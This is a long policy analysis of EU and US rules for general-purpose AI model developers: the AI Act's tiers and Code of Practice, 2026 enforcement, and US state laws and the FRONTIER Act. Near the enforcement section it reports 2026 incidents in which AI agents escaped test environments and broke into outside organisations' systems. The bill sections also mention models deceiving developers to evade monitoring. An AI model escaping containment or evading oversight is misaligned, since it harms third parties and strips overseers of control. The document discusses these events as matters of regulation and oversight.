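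The compulsory part of their proposal was the model card, a document in which each developer would have to publish enough information for the model's users to understand how it works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments' examples from current practice included the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could create penalties only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and only after a further impact assessment.

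So even the governments most opposed to regulating models accepted that developers owe information to the companies that build on their models. They differed from Parliament over whether developers should also have to reduce risks and what should happen to developers that do not comply.

Their objection to untested rules had some force, since Gebru and colleagues had found no agreed way to evaluate the models. The claim that risk lies only in the application is less convincing, because a model that recites somebody's medical records can do so as readily in a birthday-poem generator as in a hospital. Enforcement was the weakest part, because the companies most likely to notice a misleading model card are the developer's customers, who depend on the developer, cannot see its training data, and may not want to quarrel with it.

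The three governments also rejected a two-tier system, which would have put stricter duties on the most powerful models. Lighter rules for smaller developers would have favoured European companies, most of which were much smaller than their US rivals. But The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that if the code bound only the major providers, mostly American, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. France and Germany also had a commercial interest in light rules for everybody, since Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were both training foundation models. In their non-paper, the three governments openly said they wanted European companies to emerge in the global race.

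### The agreement of December 2023

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find a text that both Parliament and the three governments could accept. It sent its proposal to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, just over a week before the final round of talks. In this note from the Council of the EU, Spain observed that the Council's Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b covered different parts of the chain but seemed to have the same aims. It proposed light duties for every model and heavier ones for a few.

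Every developer would have to evaluate its model, keep technical documentation, give downstream companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The summary requirement was broader than Parliament's, which had covered only copyrighted material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

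Under Spain's proposal, a model would enter the upper tier automatically if it was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold in the final Act, or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer could still try to show that its model posed no systemic risk. The test based on business users responds to the letter's point about flaws that spread through many products, since a mediocre model used by thousands of companies can do more damage than a better one used by few. In the final Act, the number of business users is only one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model.

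The codes of practice resembled part of what the three governments had proposed. Developers could use an approved code to show that they met their duties, and those that did not follow one would have to show it another way. A footnote also called for a recital on model cards. But the duties would be law, and a new AI Office within the Commission would supervise compliance. Spain described the obligations as "very limited", presumably to reassure the governments that had asked for none beyond a model card.

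A second footnote would let a company disclaim high-risk uses of a general-purpose system only if it told its customers and also used technical means to prevent those uses, such as making the system refuse certain prompts. This is better than the Council's exemption or Parliament's silence because an exclusion counts only if the company enforces it. With an open-weight model, though, users may be able to remove such refusals.

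The negotiators met on 6 December and reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. They kept the two tiers, over the objection of France, Germany and Italy, and lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which Teichmann describes as the trigger for the enhanced duties in the final law. The agreement left out the later implementing act on which the Council had based its 2022 position, although Spain had still included a version of it for general-purpose systems in November.

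Parliament won its main point, that the Act itself should set out the duties of model developers, and it kept the written agreements between suppliers and makers of high-risk systems. It lost the rule against unfair contract terms, and the general duty to reduce risks now applies only to models with systemic risk. No developer has to hand over its model, as Engler wanted. A company that clearly forbids customers to turn its AI system into a high-risk one need not give its documentation to a customer that does so anyway, but such a ban does not exempt the company from the duties on general-purpose models.

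The software firm with the hiring tool gains a right to information about the model, which it would not have had under the Commission's proposal of 2021. But Parliament's requirement that every developer examine its training data for bias and act against it did not become a general duty. If an ordinary model marks down career breaks, its developer has to document the model but does not have to correct it. For a model in the upper tier, the duty to correct it depends on whether unfair rankings across many employers amount to a systemic risk. Spain's draft mentioned national security, public policy and public health. The final definition of systemic risk adds fundamental rights, which leaves room to argue that such rankings qualify.

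## What EU law now requires of original developers

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act contain the duties for model developers that Parliament and the Council agreed in December 2023. Article 53 lists what the developer of any general-purpose model must do, and Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models count as having systemic risk, Article 54 covers developers based outside the EU, and Article 56 provides for the Code of Practice. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

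### Which companies and models the rules cover

A company is the provider of a general-purpose model if it develops one, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, explains that this is true whether or not the company is based in the EU. OpenAI in San Francisco and Mistral in Paris therefore have the same duties.

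It is harder to say which models are general-purpose, because "significant generality" has no obvious cut-off. The Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025. As Mondaq explains, officials decided they could not list the capabilities a model must have, so they used training compute and type of output instead. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, so the threshold corresponds to the marker in the Act's preamble.

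The compute threshold is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with ten times that much compute may still fall outside the rules because it performs only one narrow task. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The software firm that sells the hiring tool provides an AI system, which other parts of the Act cover. Sending requests to a model does not make the firm a model provider, but extensive fine-tuning can, under a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model.

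### How a model enters the upper tier

A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as models improve, and applying it requires comparing models. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model.

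Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers usually plan their compute before a large training run, so the duty to notify can arise months before release. The developer can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Benchmark results far below those of the leading models would be the obvious evidence. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the tier.

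The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users can count heavily, because the annex kept Spain's figure of 10,000 registered business users as the point at which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

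Designation is meant to cover dangerous models that needed little compute, and developers can object to having their model classified this way if it needed a lot of compute but is harmless. Both safeguards depend on the Commission having good information about models it did not build. The threshold may also change, since Article 51 lets the Commission adjust it as technology develops, and the Commission describes the current figure of 10^25 as under review.

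### What every developer must document

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can ask to see
- give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model.

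The documentation for authorities differs from the documentation for customers. Annex XI requires the authorities' version to describe the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the compute used in training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The developer must also describe how it obtained and selected its data and, where applicable, how it looked for biases. Annex XII requires the customers' version to describe the type and origin of the training data, how the developer curated them, and the technical information needed to connect the model to other software. Annex XII does not mention methods for detecting bias.

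This difference matters for the software firm with the hiring tool. If the firm finds that its rankings penalise career breaks and suspects the model, it can learn in broad terms what the model was trained on. Annex XII does not entitle it to know whether the developer ever tested for this kind of bias, though the AI Office could find out. This arrangement is fairly close to what Belgium proposed in 2022. Under Article 53, the duty to inform customers is also without prejudice to trade secrets, so the conflict US officials complained about in 2022 remains partly unresolved.

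According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its template for the public summary, copyright holders should be able to see which types of content and which large public datasets a developer used. The template leaves further detail to the developer's discretion. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before it puts a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. It must give up the role if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules. Developers that publish their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has systemic risk.

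### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

For the upper tier, Article 55 adds that the developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including red-teaming, which the Act calls adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
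- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattacks.

Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks from the models' use, but only risks that could spread widely through the companies using them. A developer does not have to work out, for example, how one employer treats the bottom half of a ranking. In 2022, when the Council wanted to impose a similar duty on every developer, US officials called it impossible.

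Article 55 does not specify what an adequate evaluation is, how much risk is too much, or how soon "without undue delay" is. The legislators left these details to the Code of Practice and, eventually, to technical standards.

### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with developers, researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups. The deadline in Article 56 was 2 May 2025, but the Code did not appear until 10 July. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives judged it adequate on 1 August, a day before the duties began to apply.

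The Code has three chapters. Any developer can use the chapters on transparency and copyright to show that it meets Article 53. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the documentation and commits the developer to answer a customer's request for further information, normally within 14 days. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only developers in the upper tier, and turns the four duties in Article 55 into a procedure that runs from before training until after release. In outline, a company that signs it agrees to:

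1. Write a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks, and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others.
3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be.
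4. Compare the result with limits that it set in advance, leaving a margin for error, and release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. Put safeguards in place, such as filtering training data or monitoring requests, and secure the model against theft by outsiders, by its own staff or by the model itself.
6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, then monitor the model in use and report serious incidents.

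The Code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines. A company has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched in good time and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test for biological weapons risk, but it also lets a developer use that shortage to justify having no outside evaluators.

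The fourth step is the weakest point in the procedure, because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The limits have to be measurable, and the AI Office sees them, but two companies could set them at quite different levels and both follow the Code. The drafters had little choice, because there is no agreed level of acceptable risk for a model that might help someone build a weapon, whereas there are agreed standards for the strength of a lift cable.

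The career-break problem may fall outside this procedure because discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks. The Code directs developers to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but the developer initially decides whether to include unfair rankings in the analysis. A developer that has tested only for the four compulsory risks would probably not have looked at job applications.

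### Who signed, and what signing changes

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the published list, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced the same month that it would not sign, during a wider dispute between Brussels and US companies over the Code. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included none of the large Chinese developers.

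A company that refuses to sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that signs. According to the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. Under the same guidelines, other developers should explain their measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Article 101 lets the Commission take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

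Following the Code does not guarantee that a company has complied with the Act. Under Article 53, only companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, receive a formal presumption of conformity. This means the authorities assume that a company has met the law unless they can show otherwise.

### Dates and powers

The rules for models now follow a different timetable from the rules for the products that other companies build on them. The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that the EU passed in 2026, gives high-risk systems until late 2027 or 2028 to comply (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

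| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate and fine model developers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

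This reverses, at least temporarily, the allocation of duties that the Commission proposed in 2021. Between August 2026 and December 2027, the developer of the language model has enforceable duties under the Act, while the software firm that sells the hiring tool does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements the Commission proposed for it. Existing employment discrimination law still applies to the employer.

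The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National authorities are responsible for most AI systems, but the AI Office also supervises systems that run on a model from the same company, such as ChatGPT. If the hiring tool breaks the rules, a national authority will therefore deal with the software firm and the AI Office will deal with the developer, and each will need the other's help to see the whole chain.

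Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from model developers. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For an open-weight model, such an order would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

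Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by staying silent.

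### From dialogue to information requests

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's risk assessments and suggest improvements. The European Commission regards these as its "first tool of choice" and said they would continue, and if anything intensify, after August 2026. In March 2026 an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including the training summary that the Act already required them to publish (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, MLex, 2026).

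Two incidents that summer changed the circumstances. In mid-July, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), a testing partner had misconfigured the environment, giving Anthropic's model real internet access in what should have been a simulation.

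The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that companies had already received them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the error.

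There were two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, tests by outside evaluators, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright compliance and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Other reports apply that figure to both sets together. On 1 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests on the two subjects but would not name them (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In October, Virkkunen told the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

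The requests were headed "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. The rules look stricter for developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq reads Article 91 as requiring them to produce whatever shows that they comply, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request is in itself grounds for a fine. A request is not an accusation, and the Commission had announced no finding against any developer by early December 2026.

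On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. KultureGeek, a small French technology site, reports that the companies replied on 24 November.

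On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January at the latest, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Do the rules cover a model that escapes during testing?

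Any case against the two companies would have to deal with Article 2 of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers disagree about this, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

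The plain wording of the exemption in Article 2 gives the companies a good argument. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned test of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent breaking out of a simulation fits that definition poorly.

The Commission can point to Article 55, which expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. That phrase would add little if nothing a developer does before release counted. According to Arab48, Virkkunen has also defended the Act by saying that its rules cover the whole life of a model. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be the developer's failure to foresee and guard against an escape.

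The Commission's reading fits Article 55 better when the model was already on sale or later went on sale, because its developer then owes the duties in any case. The exemption looks much harder to overcome for a model that a company never releases. An experimental model in a laboratory may be the company's most dangerous. No court has ruled on either reading.

### Reliance on the developers' own accounts

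Critics argue that the Commission enforces the Act mostly on the basis of what developers choose to tell it. The developer calculates its own training compute and notifies the Commission if the total crosses the threshold. It also picks most of the tests, sets the limits of acceptable risk, writes the report and decides whether an event was a serious incident. The Commission can see whether the report's reasoning is consistent, but it cannot easily tell whether the developer left something out.

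In the spring of 2026 the Commission did not have access to the models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos directly by then. Part of this criticism is now out of date. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency.

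The AI Office's right to demand access to a model is of limited use without people who can test it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office can hire outside experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on developers' reports, but it gave no details.

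The summer's incidents also showed that even an honest developer can report only the events it has noticed. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The Commission can punish a company for concealing an incident, but if the company's monitoring missed the incident, the Commission would have to argue that the monitoring was inadequate, and Article 55 sets no standard for judging that.

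The AI Office can also get information from sources other than the developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations and another for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. The second channel could help the software firm with the hiring tool, which cannot otherwise make the developer answer questions its contract does not cover. But the firm would have to know enough about the model to suspect a breach, and it might hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

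The Commission also has to rely on the developer's word more for some duties than for others. Anybody can see that a company has not published a training summary, which is probably why the AI Office could write to more than 30 companies within weeks of gaining its powers. Checking whether a published summary is complete is much harder, and a company's risk assessment can look thorough even if the tests behind it were poor. On safety, the Commission asked its first detailed questions only after agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

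## The case for binding only the largest developers: US state laws and the FRONTIER Act

The EU requires at least some documentation from every developer of a general-purpose model. American safety laws for model developers mostly exempt the smaller ones. They apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and put the heavier duties on companies that also have large revenues.

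Supporters argue that only a few models could plausibly help someone kill dozens of people or disable a power grid, so regulators should concentrate on those. They add that writing a safety plan, protecting a model from theft and paying auditors cost a start-up nearly as much as a large company, and only the large company can easily afford these measures. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote the main federal bill, describes the bill as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

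This approach avoids much of the objection US officials raised in 2022, because a developer can test for a short list of extreme dangers without knowing its customers. However, it leaves out most ordinary harms. For example, these laws do not require a developer to check whether its model marks down applicants with career breaks, because that flaw will not cause a catastrophe.

### The veto of SB 1047 and the laws that followed

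California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting.

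Newsom then turned to a group of academics, whose report of June 2025 favoured disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, mostly requires developers to publish their safety practices and lets them decide what those practices should be. It omits the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the general duty of care. But it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it does not address Newsom's complaint about size. He probably accepted the threshold because the law's duties were much lighter.

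Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

- Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger to life, it has 24 hours to alert the authorities.
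- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, and it faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, and an early State Senate print required large developers to have a written safety and security protocol in place before releasing a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, with the same two thresholds as that law and a published framework. When the Act takes effect in January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

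Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and the federal bill's other author, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE among the state frontier-safety laws that the bill would displace because they also cover transparency, audits and incident reporting.

A similar Utah bill, HB 286, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". The bill's author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

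### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered research funding, teacher training and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that its safety rules applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because a single bill might have had to pass through eight House committees. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors.

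The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, replaces the $500 million test with two higher tiers that combine revenue and spending on AI development. Revenue and spending are both measured over the previous 36 months and include those of affiliates. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; incident reports |
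| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. The term covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and that happens in one of three ways: the model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, such as murder or theft; or it escapes the control of its developer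 or user.

The safety framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company protects the model's weights and responds to incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, whereas SB 53 leaves their content largely to the company.

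The bill provides for two outside checks. Large developers get a yearly audit of whether they have substantially followed their own frameworks, so a company that promised a weak test and carried it out would pass. For very large developers, a licensed independent verification organisation must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months. The company has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organisation then has a week to give its opinion on that response. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

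Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for frontier AI. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into the statute, where they would soon become outdated. This arrangement also improves on the EU's Code of Practice in one respect, because someone other than the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

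But the verifiers must apply a loose standard. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test therefore allows more danger when a company expects its model to be more useful, and companies tend to expect a great deal of their models. The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless someone dies or is seriously injured and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, but that might be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

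Very large developers would also not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to take them on, which could be a long way off if few qualified organisations apply. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Her institute supports audits for all frontier developers, while the bill would exempt those in the lowest tier.

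### Incidents, internal models and emergency orders

A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. The term covers theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

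The bill is clearer than the AI Act about models in the laboratory. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must summarise their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months unless they agree another schedule. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control under these rules, although it began in a test.

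The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the reporting rules.

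The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a rival bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it apparently would not have covered that breach.

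### Section 9(b) and the rewrite

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and users, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. A state could therefore continue to regulate employers that use AI hiring tools. It could probably also require model developers to test for hiring bias, because the clause deals mainly with catastrophic risk.

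Section 9(b) applies to far more companies than the bill's duties do, because the bill defines a developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no minimum compute or revenue. For example, California might want a company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations to publish its tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Federal law would require nothing of the company, and Section 9(b) would stop California from acting. Supporters can defend exempting small developers from federal duties, but that does not explain why states should be barred from imposing their own.

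The clause also has no end date. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models for only three years unless Congress renewed the preemption, though it covered more subjects. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Although the preemption was temporary, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June warning that technology companies would use the draft in court against state protections. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little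 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Industry representatives argue that preemption would make AI rules consistent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued at a December debate that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. That concern is reasonable for AI law in general, but it has less force for frontier safety laws, because a small business would rarely train a model above 10^26 operations and the main state laws already resemble one another. Fiefia, on the same panel, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that objection applies even more to a permanent one.

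On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

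Floor preemption would protect laws such as SB 53 only if someone can tell which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. SB 53 has a weaker deadline for incident reports, allowing 15 days where the FRONTIER Act allows three. But SB 53 puts its heavier duties on any frontier developer with revenue above $500 million, while the federal bill covers only those that also spend $1 billion on AI. A court might keep half of SB 53 if it compared the laws provision by provision, but it could keep or discard all of it if it compared them as a whole. The full text of the federal bill might settle this, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted at the end of November that Trahan had not released it.

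The bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again, if it does not become law before the new House meets on 3 January 2027. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation by then, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Obernolte had not endorsed Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. That would give her an easier path through the House but less Republican support, and President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

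### Do the thresholds find the dangerous developers?

A compute threshold works as a measure of danger only as long as dangerous capabilities require that much compute. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a capability every year, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years. A company could then reach it without any duties under the American laws.

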